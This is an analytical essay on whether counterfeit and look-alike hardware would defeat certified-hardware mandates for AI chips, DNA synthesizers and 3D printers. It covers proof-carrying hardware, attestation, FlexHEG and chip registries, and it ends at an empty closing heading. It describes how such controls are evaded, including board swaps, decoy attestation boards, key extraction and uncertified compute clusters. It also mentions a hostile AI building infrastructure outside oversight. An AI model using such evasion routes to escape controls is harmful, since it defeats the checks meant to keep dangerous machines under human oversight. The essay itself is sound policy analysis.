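# Counterfeit and gray-market electronics as a threat to certified-hardware mandates

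## What certified-hardware mandates require and what counts as a look-alike device

A certified-hardware mandate lets people sell or run a class of machine only if it contains hardware that an authority has approved. Some AI safety proposals call for such mandates on machines that could do great harm if misused or controlled by a hostile AI, such as the chips that train and run AI models, military drones and the machines that make DNA to order. Before the machine acts, the approved hardware would run a proof check, which verifies a mathematical proof, a digital signature or a licence. If the check failed, the machine would stay idle.

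A certified-hardware mandate works only on machines that contain the approved hardware. A look-alike device is any device that can take a certified device's place but lacks a working proof check. Some look-alikes are illegal fakes, and others are ordinary products that anyone may buy. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2013), the trade body of American chipmakers, traces counterfeit semiconductors back to at least the 1970s.

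### Proof-carrying code, provable contracts and provably compliant hardware

The vocabulary comes mostly from Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), *Provably safe systems*, a manifesto by an MIT physicist and a computer scientist who works on AI safety. It starts from the observation that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. Finding a proof can take enormous effort because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length allowed, while checking one takes a single pass. The checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, is about 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. No AI, however clever, can produce a valid proof of a false statement, so a small, simple device could check the work of an AI that nobody trusts or understands.

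Proof-carrying code is the oldest of Tegmark and Omohundro's terms. The computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s that a program arrive with a proof that it is safe, which the recipient checks before running the program. Early uses checked modest properties, such as whether a program ever confuses one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro extend the term to software that carries a proof that it will meet any formal specification, which is an exact, machine-readable statement of what the software may and may not do.

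A provable contract is secure hardware that controls a physical action and checks beforehand that the action complies with a formal specification. Despite the name, no court enforces it. The hardware may check a full proof or a cryptographic signature, which is a number that only the holder of a secret key could have produced. Checking a signature is much less ambitious, and engineers know how to build hardware that does it.

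Tegmark and Omohundro's paper defines provably compliant hardware in two ways. One definition is hardware that operates under a provable contract. The other, in the paper's table of terms, is hardware that provably meets a formal specification, such as a lock that opens only for the correct key or a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI) that will not run code without a proof. The second definition is more demanding because it requires a proof about a physical object that people can heat, cut open and rewire. Tegmark and Omohundro list a workable theory of such hardware and provable tamper detection among the problems they want other researchers to solve.

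In one sentence, the paper proposes that every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware be required to ensure that the hardware runs no code without a proof of compliance with agreed safety standards. It compares this with drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the standards. It also extends the idea to DNA synthesizers, drones and the factories that make AI chips.

A recent software system shows what a gate of this kind needs to be effective. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes the Airlock, a program that stands between an AI agent and its tools. In the paper's example, a travel agency's AI agent books a family's trip and must attach a proof to every booking, payment or message. The Airlock runs the action only if the proof shows that it respects the contract, which limits total spending to 2,000 euros, allows the passport to be sent only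 to the consulate, and excludes hotels rated below 7. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi prove that these limits hold even for a malicious agent. The guarantee depends on the Airlock being the agent's only channel to the outside world and having custody of the passport, so that an agent that got around it would have no passport to send.

### A DNA synthesizer with and without the check

A DNA synthesizer builds a strand of DNA one chemical letter at a time. Pumps and valves deliver the reagents, and a controller board sends the electrical signals that open and close them. Tegmark and Omohundro do not describe the inside of a certified synthesizer, but one built on their principles might handle a job like this:

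1. The user sends the controller a DNA sequence, along with a proof that the sequence meets the authority's specification or the authority's signature on that sequence.
2. The controller works out for itself what the proof has to establish, so the user cannot slip in a valid proof of something else.
3. A small checking program goes through the proof line by line. For a signature it does a short calculation with the authority's public key.
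4. If the check succeeds, the controller runs the pumps. If it fails, no signal leaves the board.

The board would also have sensors to detect if someone opened the casing, and it would respond by erasing its secret keys, a defense called zeroisation.

Probably no one could write a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. One participant in the online discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argued that such a proof would have to cover every indirect effect of the sequence on human biology, which no known technique can do. A signature from a committee of experts avoids that difficulty.

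This does not help if the owner replaces the certified board with one that has the same connectors but no checking program. The pumps respond to voltages from either board, so the new board can read the sequence and send the signals to make the DNA. The owner doesn't have to break any cryptography or find a flaw in a proof, because the theorems are still true of the certified board, which is no longer in the machine. Zeroisation doesn't help either, because the pumps never needed the keys. The Airlock is different because it holds something the agent cannot do without.

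The owner does not have to open the machine either, since a synthesizer made before the mandate would work just as well. Omohundro conceded something similar in the same discussion, saying that older systems without verified safety will be open to attack during the transition and that the end state requires all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure. Only something outside the controller can stop an unchecked synthesizer, for instance a reagent supplier that serves only machines that can prove their identity.

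### The kinds of look-alike device

The literature on counterfeits already classifies most of these devices, though for other purposes. No definition of a counterfeit part is universally accepted. The Semiconductor Industry Association endorses a broad one that the US Department of Commerce published in 2010. It covers unauthorized copies, parts that depart from the original maker's design or standards, parts from unauthorized producers, used or defective parts sold as new or working, and parts with false markings or documents. The US military's contract clause, *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), is narrower and counts a part as counterfeit only if someone has knowingly passed it off as an authentic, unmodified original.

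Under the military clause, a controller board is not counterfeit if its maker openly sells it as having no proof check. A certified synthesizer whose owner has disabled the check is not counterfeit either, until someone sells it as intact.

*Anti-Counterfeit Techniques* (Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor, 2013) divides counterfeit chips into seven types, listed in the first seven rows below. The last two rows cover devices outside this scheme. The legal column summarizes US law before any mandate, and the final column assumes that the part in question is the one that should do the checking.

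| Kind | What happens | Who is deceived | Illegal? | Lacks the proof check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycled | A seller pulls a chip from scrapped equipment and sells it as new | The buyer | Yes, when the seller passes it off as new | Usually not, if the chip once had one, though wear or rough removal may have broken it |
| Remarked | A seller replaces the printed number, grade or date | The buyer | Yes | Yes, if an uncertified chip now bears a certified chip's number; no, if only the grade or date is false |
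| Overproduced | A factory makes more chips than its contract allows and sells the surplus | The design's owner, and a buyer who assumes normal testing | A breach of contract, but generally outside the federal counterfeiting crime | Usually not, since the circuit is the same, though it may lack an approved key |
| Out-of-specification | Someone sells chips that failed the factory's tests | The buyer | Yes, if the seller knowingly passes them off as good | Possibly, if the fault lies in the checking circuit |
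| Cloned | Another firm copies the design | The buyer, if the clone bears the original brand; otherwise perhaps nobody | Yes with a false brand; without one it depends on how the firm got the design | Yes, if the copyist left it out |
| Tampered | Someone alters the circuit or its built-in software | The buyer, and often the maker | Usually | Yes, if the check was the target |
| Falsely documented | A seller forges test results or certificates | The buyer, and any inspector who relies on the papers | Yes | Very likely, if the forged paper is the safety certificate |
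| Legal substitute | A firm sells, under its own name, a part that fits the same socket | Nobody | No | Yes, unless its maker chose to include one |
| Genuine, with the check removed | An owner or repairer disables the check in a certified device | Nobody, until someone resells it as intact | Varies | Yes |

Counterfeits and look-alikes overlap less than one might expect. Guin, Huang and colleagues (2014) report in *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* that recycled and remarked parts make up more than 80 percent of reported counterfeit incidents. Many of these parts would still contain whatever check their makers built in. In the two rows where the check is most reliably absent, nobody is deceived, and counterfeiting statistics do not count those devices. Forged certificates deserve more attention than they get in a literature concerned mainly with chips that fail early. Talukder, Ferdaus and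 Rahman (2021), in *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips*, give faked safety and security certification as their example of this type of counterfeit, and under a mandate a seller would need to forge such a certificate more than anything else.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Trademark Counterfeiting*, an archived guide for prosecutors, describes gray-market goods as genuine goods with genuine marks, sold outside the trademark owner's authorized channels. Congress did not intend the criminal law on counterfeiting to cover them. It also exempted overruns, so if a trademark owner licenses a factory to make 500,000 umbrellas and the factory makes a million, the extra half million do not bear counterfeit marks. A certified synthesizer from the gray market would still have its proof check, so it is not a look-alike device. But it may end up with someone the maker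 would never have supplied, which is a problem for export controls more than for the check.

### Deceived buyers and willing buyers

A buyer of a look-alike device may be deceived into thinking it is certified, or may know it is not and want it anyway. Both kinds of buyer could appear in a scenario Tegmark and Omohundro discuss, in which a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus and hires a chemistry laboratory to make the DNA. If the laboratory owns a certified synthesizer, the machine will not run the job. If a dealer has sold the laboratory a fake, the job goes through even though nobody there meant any harm. If the group buys an uncertified machine of its own, it does not need the laboratory.

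The honest laboratory needs information. If it had a test that exposed the fake, a record that traced the machine to its maker, or a list of reliable dealers, it would use them and send the machine back. The military clause relies on this kind of cooperation. It requires contractors to inspect and test parts, trace them to their source, and quarantine and report the suspicious ones. These measures would not stop the terrorist group, which wants a machine that fails the authenticity test. To stop willing buyers, a government has to act against sellers, restrict possession, or control the supplies and services that the machine needs.

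American counterfeiting law does little about willing buyers. The crime in the U.S. Code's *Trafficking in counterfeit goods or services* requires a commercial purpose or private financial gain. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement*, an archived account of what Congress meant by the law, explains that a person who knowingly buys counterfeit-marked goods for personal use commits no crime under it. That is reasonable for goods like handbags, but a certified-hardware mandate would need its own rule about possession or use.

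A device can also pass from a willing buyer to a deceived one. This happens when an owner removes the check from a synthesizer and later sells it as certified.

### How far ordinary counterfeits are a guide

No government is known to require the kind of proof check that Tegmark and Omohundro describe. The closest U.S. proposal is the Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling advanced AI chips. In mid-November 2026, it was still under negotiation for inclusion in the annual defense bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps verify whether someone has diverted them, and periodic visits by inspectors could count as one. The quoted text would not require chips to check a proof before running a program.

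Even the feasibility of chip tracking is disputed. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do the tracking. The chipmakers' trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements untested and potentially infeasible.

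So the evidence on look-alikes has to come from ordinary parts and products, which are an imperfect guide. Most counterfeiters resell scrap as new or pass off a cheap grade as an expensive one to make money, and they have no interest in defeating a safety rule. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) treats malicious changes to a chip's circuits and counterfeit parts as related but distinct problems, and evidence about counterfeit parts cannot be assumed to apply to malicious changes.

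The record of counterfeits could overstate or understate the threat to a mandate. Many of the recorded counterfeits only had to imitate a printed label, and a chip that must answer a cryptographic challenge is harder to imitate. Guin and colleagues point out that designers can build such defenses into new chips but cannot add them to designs already in production, which include many of the parts that counterfeiters copy. A mandate would presumably start with new designs. But it would also create customers who want the check removed, and some of them would have more skill and patience than a scrap dealer. And while a manufacturer that buys millions of chips can tolerate a few bad ones, a rule meant to keep dangerous DNA out of the wrong hands could fail because of a single machine.

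## The case that look-alike devices can be kept out

Supporters of certified-hardware mandates offer two ways to keep look-alike devices out. One is to require every certified device to prove its identity before it receives data, software or supplies. The other is to control who makes, sells and buys the hardware, so that few look-alikes reach customers.

### Protection that starts at the factory

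Tegmark and Omohundro would lock down nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then GPUs, the factories that make them and the supply chains behind both. Under their scheme, chip plants would not sell any GPU without provable safety checks. Very few plants can make AI chips, so uncertified ones would have few possible sources.

A chip from an approved plant could still be a look-alike if someone tampered with it during manufacture. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack in which a saboteur adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. A rarely used instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. Their main defense is protected manufacturing, followed by provenance, a trustworthy record of where the chip has been since it left the plant. They also want engineers to design chips that are easy to inspect, with sensors guaranteed to detect physical changes above a certain size.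 A buyer who doubted the record could then examine the chip.

Once installed, the devices would form networks that detect intrusion, with exact rules for when each device should warn the others. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any single piece of hardware, so they want the whole system to survive such losses. If an owner replaced a certified board, the board would presumably drop out of the network, and its absence would be a warning. That would stop the owner only if the machine needed the network for something.

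### How a device proves its identity

Attestation is a device's cryptographic answer to a challenge. It is an existing technology. Nvidia, for example, supports it for AI chips, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report for the British research funder ARIA. Suppose that a company sells reagents only to certified DNA synthesizers. The company is the relying party, and a typical exchange would go like this:

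1. At the factory, the synthesizer's security chip generates a private key for signing and a matching public key for checking its signatures. The private key stays inside the chip.
2. The authority that approves synthesizers signs a certificate linking the public key to an approved model and serial number.
3. When the laboratory orders reagents, the company sends the synthesizer a long random number that it has never used before.
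4. The chip signs this number with its private key, usually together with a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the software it is running. It sends back the signature, the hash and the certificate.
5. The company checks the authority's signature on the certificate, and then uses the public key to check the chip's signature on the random number and the hash. It compares the hash with those of approved software. Finally, it looks for the certificate on a revocation list, where the authority records devices it no longer trusts, for instance because their keys have leaked.

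If all these checks succeed, the company ships the reagents.

A counterfeiter can copy the casing, the serial number and even the certificate, which is not secret, but none of this helps without the private key. Recordings of a real synthesizer's answers don't help either, because each answer fits only one random number. If the numbers are 128 bits long, someone who has recorded answers to a million of them has about 1 chance in 3 × 10³² of having the answer to the next one.

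The company learns that something with access to an approved private key just signed its number. If the key has never left its chip, a certified chip took part in the exchange, but this doesn't show that the chip controls the pumps. The laboratory could keep a certified board on a shelf to answer challenges while an uncertified board runs the synthesizer. The exchange also doesn't show who owns the machine or, without further measurement, where it is. If someone has extracted the key, as attackers have done with some commercial devices, any number of impostors can give correct answers until the authority revokes the certificate.

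### Tying useful work to the check

The trick with the board on the shelf works because the synthesizer can make DNA without the certified chip. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) proposal tries to rule this out for AI chips. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo outlining the idea, requires that nobody be able to bypass the check, even by highly sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the device.

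In Petrie and Aarne's design, a small "guarantee processor" checks that the AI chip follows the agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a computation. A secure enclosure protects the hardware. If someone breaks in, the enclosure can destroy the chip, for example by discharging capacitors through it.

Security depends largely on where the guarantee processor sits. An engineer could plug it into a spare slot in the server, where it would observe the AI chip but not carry its data. This is quick to install, but an owner might feed it false readings or, without a good enclosure, unplug it and keep using the chip. Software checks can provide good evidence of what a chip has run, but they don't stop the owner from running other software that has no checks. For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", which puts the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and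 instructions enter the enclosure, so removing it also cuts off the chip.

The interlock can also encrypt the links between chips, which matters because training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. The operator first declares which chips will communicate. Each guarantee processor then gets the public keys of the chips it will send data to, either from an outside governance body, which can refuse, or from a table stored on the device. The processor generates a random session key, encrypts copies of it with the recipients' public keys, and uses it to encrypt the data it sends. A look-alike chip has no approved private key, so it cannot recover the session key and decrypt the data.

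The computing overhead of encryption seems bearable. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on the fast links of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, would take about 3 percent of its computing power, and encrypting the traffic on its slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5 percent.

The 2024 memo also suggests encrypting an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that only specified FlexHEG devices can use them. Like the Airlock with its passport, the certified hardware would then hold something the user needs. A laboratory that bought powerful uncertified chips would not be able to run the model on them.

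Locking the chip's firmware, its built-in software, is less secure than using session keys, which are new each time. The chip could need a key to decrypt its firmware, and that key could depend on the enclosure being intact. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, derives a key from tiny irregularities in an object, such as the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall. Cutting through the wall changes those properties, so the key is lost. But Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker needs to obtain the decrypted firmware only once to unlock every chip of that type, and one rogue employee could leak it.

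These methods all work by withholding information, so they suit AI chips better than DNA synthesizers, which need reagents that can't be encrypted. A manufacturer could put the reagents in a cartridge with a valve that opens only for a certified board, but an owner could drain the cartridge and use the contents elsewhere.

Another disadvantage of adding a guarantee processor after manufacture is that a smuggler could divert the complete, working chip before the processor is fitted. Putting the guarantee processor on the same piece of silicon makes this much harder, since the factory never produces one without the other. But this approach is slow. Petrie and Aarne, who wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from the time a manufacturer started work, to displace unprotected ones in the most advanced AI development.

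### Chips that never had the check

Encrypted links keep a look-alike chip out of a certified cluster, but they don't prevent someone from building a cluster entirely from uncertified chips and training a model on it.

The 2024 memo argues that central chip registries, location tracking and human inspections would be unnecessary because each chip would check compliance locally. A footnote leaves the security of the assembly chain out of scope.

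Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think a system without a registry is conceivable, but only if the devices are perfectly tamper-proof, they can block every violation, and nobody is worried about misuse of chips that lack the mechanism. They consider it very unlikely that all three conditions will hold when governments first rely on FlexHEG. For a certified-hardware mandate, the last condition amounts to assuming that look-alikes are not a problem.

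Aarne and Petrie propose tracking hardware from its source. An international body would register chip plants, important manufacturing equipment, data centers and AI chips, including chips without FlexHEG. Inspectors would make random visits to check that the registered owner still had the chips and had not joined them into a powerful secret cluster. A census based on manufacturers' records would cover chips already in use, and some of those might be sent back to have FlexHEG fitted. Intelligence agencies would look for anything the registry had missed.

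Under the proposal, inspectors would also test a random sample of new FlexHEG devices. If saboteurs slip *n* compromised devices into production, and each device has a probability *p* of being sampled, the chance that inspectors test at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they test one device in a thousand, that chance is 63 percent when there are 1,000 compromised devices, but only about 1 percent when there are ten.

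The rest of Aarne and Petrie's plan also relies on serious evasion requiring many chips. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, even though the best ones are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data-center chips. They argue that anyone buying enough cards to compete with a major AI developer would attract attention, and that small users would be unlikely to get the weights of powerful models. They accept that malicious actors could still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power. If this proved dangerous, they would rely on AI-assisted police and intelligence work, because recalling the cards already in people's homes would be impractical.

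This position is reasonable if the aim is to govern the largest AI projects. It does not apply to DNA synthesizers, where one unregistered machine could defeat the purpose of the mandate.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, likewise separates checking declared computing, which chips can help with, from searching for undeclared computing. Its methods for finding hidden data centers include whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. It concludes that states could eventually become confident in such a verification system, but that its technical layers will probably remain possible to circumvent until research and infrastructure advance substantially.

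### Authorized distributors, liability and reporting

The case for controlling trade comes largely from efforts to stop counterfeit military parts. In November 2011 the US Senate Armed Services Committee held a hearing, published as *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012). The chairman, Carl Levin, blamed counterfeiters in China and the Chinese government's failure to stop them. But several of his proposed remedies targeted American contractors, whom Congress could regulate.

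The simplest remedy is to buy from authorized distributors. Brian Toohey, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, asked the government to buy critical parts from them "when available". These distributors get their stock from the original maker under contract, so counterfeiters have few opportunities to introduce fakes. They also know how the parts have been stored, which matters because moisture, static electricity or rough handling can ruin a genuine chip without leaving a visible mark.

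Testing parts from other sellers is less reliable because counterfeiters adapt. Vivek Kamath, who ran supply chain operations at the defense contractor Raytheon, told the committee's investigators that by the time his company had worked out how to test for the latest fakes, the counterfeiters had found a way around the test.

Levin also wanted contractors to pay for replacing any counterfeit part they had installed, whatever their type of contract. He cited suspect memory chips in the mission computers of a missile defense system. Replacing them cost taxpayers nearly $2.7 million.

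Making contractors liable for counterfeit parts might change where they buy. Suppose a part costs $10 from an authorized distributor and $3 from a broker, and one in every 100 of the broker's parts is fake. If the government pays for repairs, the contractor saves $7 on each part by buying from the broker. If the contractor has to spend $2,000 replacing each fake, that adds an average of $20 to the cost of each broker part, bringing it to $23, and the authorized distributor is cheaper.

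That calculation holds only if fakes become known. Liability alone gives a contractor a reason to keep quiet about them, so mandatory reporting is important. Levin said his staff had identified about 1,800 suspect cases, and that the vast majority appeared not to have been reported to the military or criminal authorities. He wanted contractors to tell the military promptly and to file reports in a shared database to warn other buyers.

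In one case, a warning could have alerted a Texas manufacturer of military components to suspected counterfeits. A recycling company sold the manufacturer transistors as new, then offered parts from the same lot to two other customers, who turned them down. A laboratory working for one of those customers identified the parts as suspected counterfeits and told the recycler, but the recycler did not tell the manufacturer. Congress and the Defense Department later adopted versions of several of Levin's proposals.

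In June 2026 the Electronic Components Industry Association (ECIA, 2026) published a position paper urging companies to buy and sell only through authorized channels. It warned that brokers and the gray market expose buyers to counterfeits, badly stored parts and parts of unknown origin. In the press release, *ECIA Calls on Industry to Uphold Authorized Channel Standards*, the association's president, David Loftus, said there was "no acceptable compromise on this point" when a single failed component could cost lives. The association has a commercial interest, since authorized sellers gain the business that brokers lose, but that doesn't make its reasoning about parts of unknown origin wrong.

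### The independent distributors' reply

Independent distributors reply that authorized ones often don't have the part. Thomas Sharpe made this argument at the 2011 hearing as vice president of SMT Corporation, an independent distributor specializing in obsolete parts for defense and aerospace companies. He agreed that counterfeiting was serious and getting much worse, and he had seen people in the Chinese city of Shantou openly processing scrap chips for resale. But he said a great deal of material for older weapons had to come from independent sellers.

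Levin's own figures support him. A manufacturer may produce a chip for 18 months, while the weapon that contains it stays in service for 18 years or longer. Military demand is often too small to keep a production line open. Levin acknowledged that someone repairing an old system may have little choice but to buy on the open market, and Toohey conceded the same with the phrase "when available."

Tobin (2025), in *Executive Commentary*, a column for manufacturers' sales representatives, complains that brokers are rebranding themselves as independents, but acknowledges that buyers have long turned to brokers after trying every authorized source. Shortages can also push buyers to brokers. A rule that buyers use only authorized sources is easy to follow for a part in current production, but may be impossible for one that its maker discontinued ten years ago.

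Sharpe wanted buyers to use a small number of independent distributors and check them thoroughly. He said the contractors he knew of were cutting their lists to three or four suppliers, which had to pass extensive audits and document their tests. This would be a big change from what the committee's investigation found. According to ERAI, a company that tracks problem parts and suppliers, the military supply chain relied on hundreds of unvetted independent distributors.

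Sharpe had an obvious interest in an arrangement that kept companies like SMT in business, but he also asked the government to pay for new circuit-board designs that would reduce the need for obsolete parts, which would have shrunk his own market.

Under a new mandate, the authority could avoid some of this trouble by approving a synthesizer only if its maker promised to supply certified replacement boards for as long as the machine remained in use. Otherwise, a laboratory with a broken board and no authorized supplier would have an honest reason to buy from a broker.

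### What would have to be true

Attestation and encrypted hardware can keep look-alikes out only if private keys stay inside certified chips and the authority finds out quickly when one leaks. Every dangerous machine must also depend on something that a relying party can withhold, and that party must be willing to lose a sale by withholding it. Machines without the check, whether old, exempt or secretly made, must be too few or too weak to do the harm the mandate is meant to prevent.

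Controlling buying and selling requires authorized sellers who can supply the parts people want for as long as they want them. Buyers must prefer certified devices, or at least stand to lose money if they install a fake. Someone must also detect and report fakes, and the people selling them must be within reach of the law. Liability does little to stop a buyer who willingly fits an uncertified board to a synthesizer and keeps using it.

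## The case that look-alike devices will get through

A skeptic can expect the mandate to fail because of uncertified devices, even if the certified hardware has a flawless proof and an unbreakable enclosure.

### A check restrains only the device that contains it

The theorems about a DNA synthesizer's certified board cover every possible job but only one design of board, so they remain true even when an owner swaps that board out. The conclusion that no synthesizer in a country will run an unsigned job also requires the assumption that every synthesizer there gets its signals from a board with a working check. Studying the certified board cannot establish this, because it depends on what people have built, sold and plugged in.

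Tegmark and Omohundro compare their guarantees to the laws of physics, saying that a compliant GPU can no more run forbidden code than the universe can contain a perpetual motion machine. That may be true of a compliant GPU, but a proof check, unlike a law of physics, constrains only the machines that have one. They also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may well find. The same reasoning counts against a mandate. As long as one synthesizer without the check exists, nobody can prove that all synthesizers refuse unsigned jobs, and using that synthesizer is the way to violate the rule.

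3D printers, for example, will work with any controller. *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026), an article by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, compares the common type to a computer-controlled hot glue gun. The printer follows a text file of simple commands, such as moving between two positions while pushing out plastic. The file for one plain rectangular part is 173,490 lines long, and the printer can follow it without any representation of the finished object.

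Two American states have passed laws for 3D printers that come closer to a proof check than the Chip Security Act does. California signed its law in September 2026. It concerns technology that stops a printer from starting any job until an algorithm has checked that the file would not produce a firearm. *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, in the Syracuse Law Review, describes New York's law, which would have printers compare each design with a database of gun parts. New York plans to introduce the algorithms in 2029, but can delay them if an expert panel finds they are not yet feasible.

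EFF expects many manufacturers to comply with such laws by making printers that accept only files signed by approved software. This signature check would be much like the one on the certified synthesizer and would have the same limitation. EFF's *Reject AB 2047* (2026) points out that someone intent on making gun parts could build a printer from common components. *Why Proposed "Blocking Technologies" for 3D Printers Are a Terrible Idea*, a blog post, adds that open-source software and easily available parts can handle every step from the design file to the motion commands.

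The California law does little about home-built printers. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), bans selling a printer that lacks the blocking technology or transferring one for payment. It does not ban building or owning such a printer, or removing the technology, although other California laws restrict making the guns. Earlier versions, collected in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), would have made it a crime to disable the technology with intent to manufacture firearms, but legislators dropped that provision.

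Even the ban on sales may never take effect, because it depends on ASTM International, a standards body, publishing a standard that shows the technology is feasible. If ASTM has not done so by July 2029, the state can stop checking. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, predicts that ASTM never will, because gun parts often have the same shapes as harmless objects. If a check only looked for an authority's signature, the authority would have to recognize dangerous designs instead.

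A mandate needs control over the supply of alternatives, and how hard that is depends on the machine. Hobby printers are an easy case for the skeptics because the parts are cheap and common, but nobody can build a leading AI chip from hardware-store parts.

### When supplying look-alikes pays

Even where look-alikes are hard to make, someone may find it worth the trouble. Selling one more look-alike is profitable on average if

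*p* − *c* > *q* × *L*

where *p* is the sale price, *c* is the cost of making and delivering the unit, *q* is the chance that selling it gets the seller caught, and *L* is what the seller then loses in fines, seized stock and future business.

These figures are invented for illustration. Before a mandate, an ordinary synthesizer board sells for $500. A counterfeiter can make a copy for $300 and sell it for $400, for a profit of $100. Each sale also carries a 1 percent chance of being caught, which would cost the counterfeiter $50,000, so the expected loss per sale is $500 and the business isn't worth starting.

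A mandate raises the price of a legal board to $2,000, because its maker has to pay for the checking hardware, the secure enclosure and the approval process. The counterfeiter pays for none of these, so a fake still costs $300 to make, but a deceived buyer will now pay $1,500 for it.

A willing buyer might pay more than the legal price. If that price is $2,000 and a laboratory would pay an extra $3,000 to run any job without a check, it would pay up to $5,000 for a board that allows this.

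| Illustrative case | Sale price | Unit cost | Margin | Expected loss | Average result per board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mandate | $400 | $300 | $100 | $500 | $400 loss |
| After it, deceived buyer | $1,500 | $300 | $1,200 | $500 | $700 profit |
| After it, willing buyer | $5,000 | $300 | $4,700 | $500 | $4,200 profit |

With the same $50,000 loss, the chance of getting caught would have to rise above 2.4 percent to deter sales to deceived buyers, and above 9.4 percent to deter sales to willing ones. Sellers would probably be caught less often when the buyer is willing, because a laboratory that wanted an unchecked board has good reason to keep quiet, while one that discovers it has bought a fake may report the seller.

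The profit condition leaves out the cost of designing the look-alike, and that cost helps the mandate when the market is small. A counterfeiter who spent $70,000 on the design would have to sell 100 boards to deceived buyers to recover it. But this protection disappears if someone publishes a working design. EFF expects skilled users to find and publish ways around gun detection, which anyone able to print a gun today could then follow. Some skilled users might publish for free, and the profit condition wouldn't apply to them.

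Print-blocking laws show how a mandate could raise prices, though not by how much. EFF's *Print Blocking is Anti-Consumer* (2026) argues that these laws would impose upfront and continuing costs on manufacturers, especially small ones. Manufacturers would have to develop or license a detection algorithm and keep its database current. They could also use the mandate to tie customers to their own software and printing materials.

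The restrictions would also affect people who have no interest in guns. EFF expects the algorithms to block some toys, decorative models and film props because they look like firearms. Customers whose legitimate prints keep getting blocked have a reason to want a printer without the algorithms. Some game console owners similarly buy modchips, which make a console accept software its maker did not sign. The market for look-alikes could therefore include many more people than the mandate is meant to stop.

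Governments could change these numbers by subsidizing certified boards, approving legitimate jobs quickly, or raising the seller's expected loss through the reporting and liability rules that Levin wanted for military parts. A mandate that bans uncertified devices but leaves certified ones expensive and inconvenient makes counterfeiting more attractive.

### Whether proofs reach the physical world

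In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that the certified device itself can have the guarantees its supporters want. He argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, while a machine in a laboratory is a physical object.

Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of bugs. But they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

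DNA is even harder. Dickson argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effect on a person would require simulating the virus and the human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell of 2 billion atoms. A human body has roughly 36 trillion cells. AI has since become very good at proving theorems, but Dickson had already accepted that it would help with proofs. He thought building an accurate model and collecting the data for it were harder problems.

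The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly argues that anyone who proves a system safe according to a model of the world must still show that the model matches the world. The speaker, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, estimated that proving synthesized DNA safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dickson's last challenge is the most relevant to look-alikes. Even if a synthesizer came with a correct proof that it cannot make harmful DNA, the buyer would still need to know that the proof describes that particular machine. The buyer would have to confirm that the wiring matches the design and that nobody has added a back door, which might mean taking the machine apart. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would need intensive, continuous inspection. Attestation would confirm only that an approved key is present,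 not that the hardware matches its design.

In the comments under the essay, Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark wanted proofs of much more mundane properties than Dickson assumed. If an authority signed DNA sequences, the proof would show only that the hardware refuses to run unsigned ones. To address tampering, engineers would model what a specified class of attackers could physically do and design a device that provably resists those attacks. Reliable records of a component's manufacture and maintenance would help establish that it was the right one.

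This is a good answer to the objection about simulating human bodies. It is less convincing about physical hardware, because the proof still depends on someone listing the possible attacks correctly. Another commenter cited ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, as evidence that formal verification already works for physical systems. But a third replied that the proof covered only part of the problem and assumed that planes respond correctly to the controls.

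Omohundro conceded that older systems would be open to attack during the transition, which he said might involve "great hardship and loss of life". He doubted that society would replace its insecure power-grid controllers, phone systems and voting machines until a major event forced it to. If he is right, unchecked machines could remain in use for years after certified ones are ready. When a commenter suggested that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure outside the protected one, he called the problem potentially huge and said he did not yet understand the dynamics very well.

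### The owners' objection

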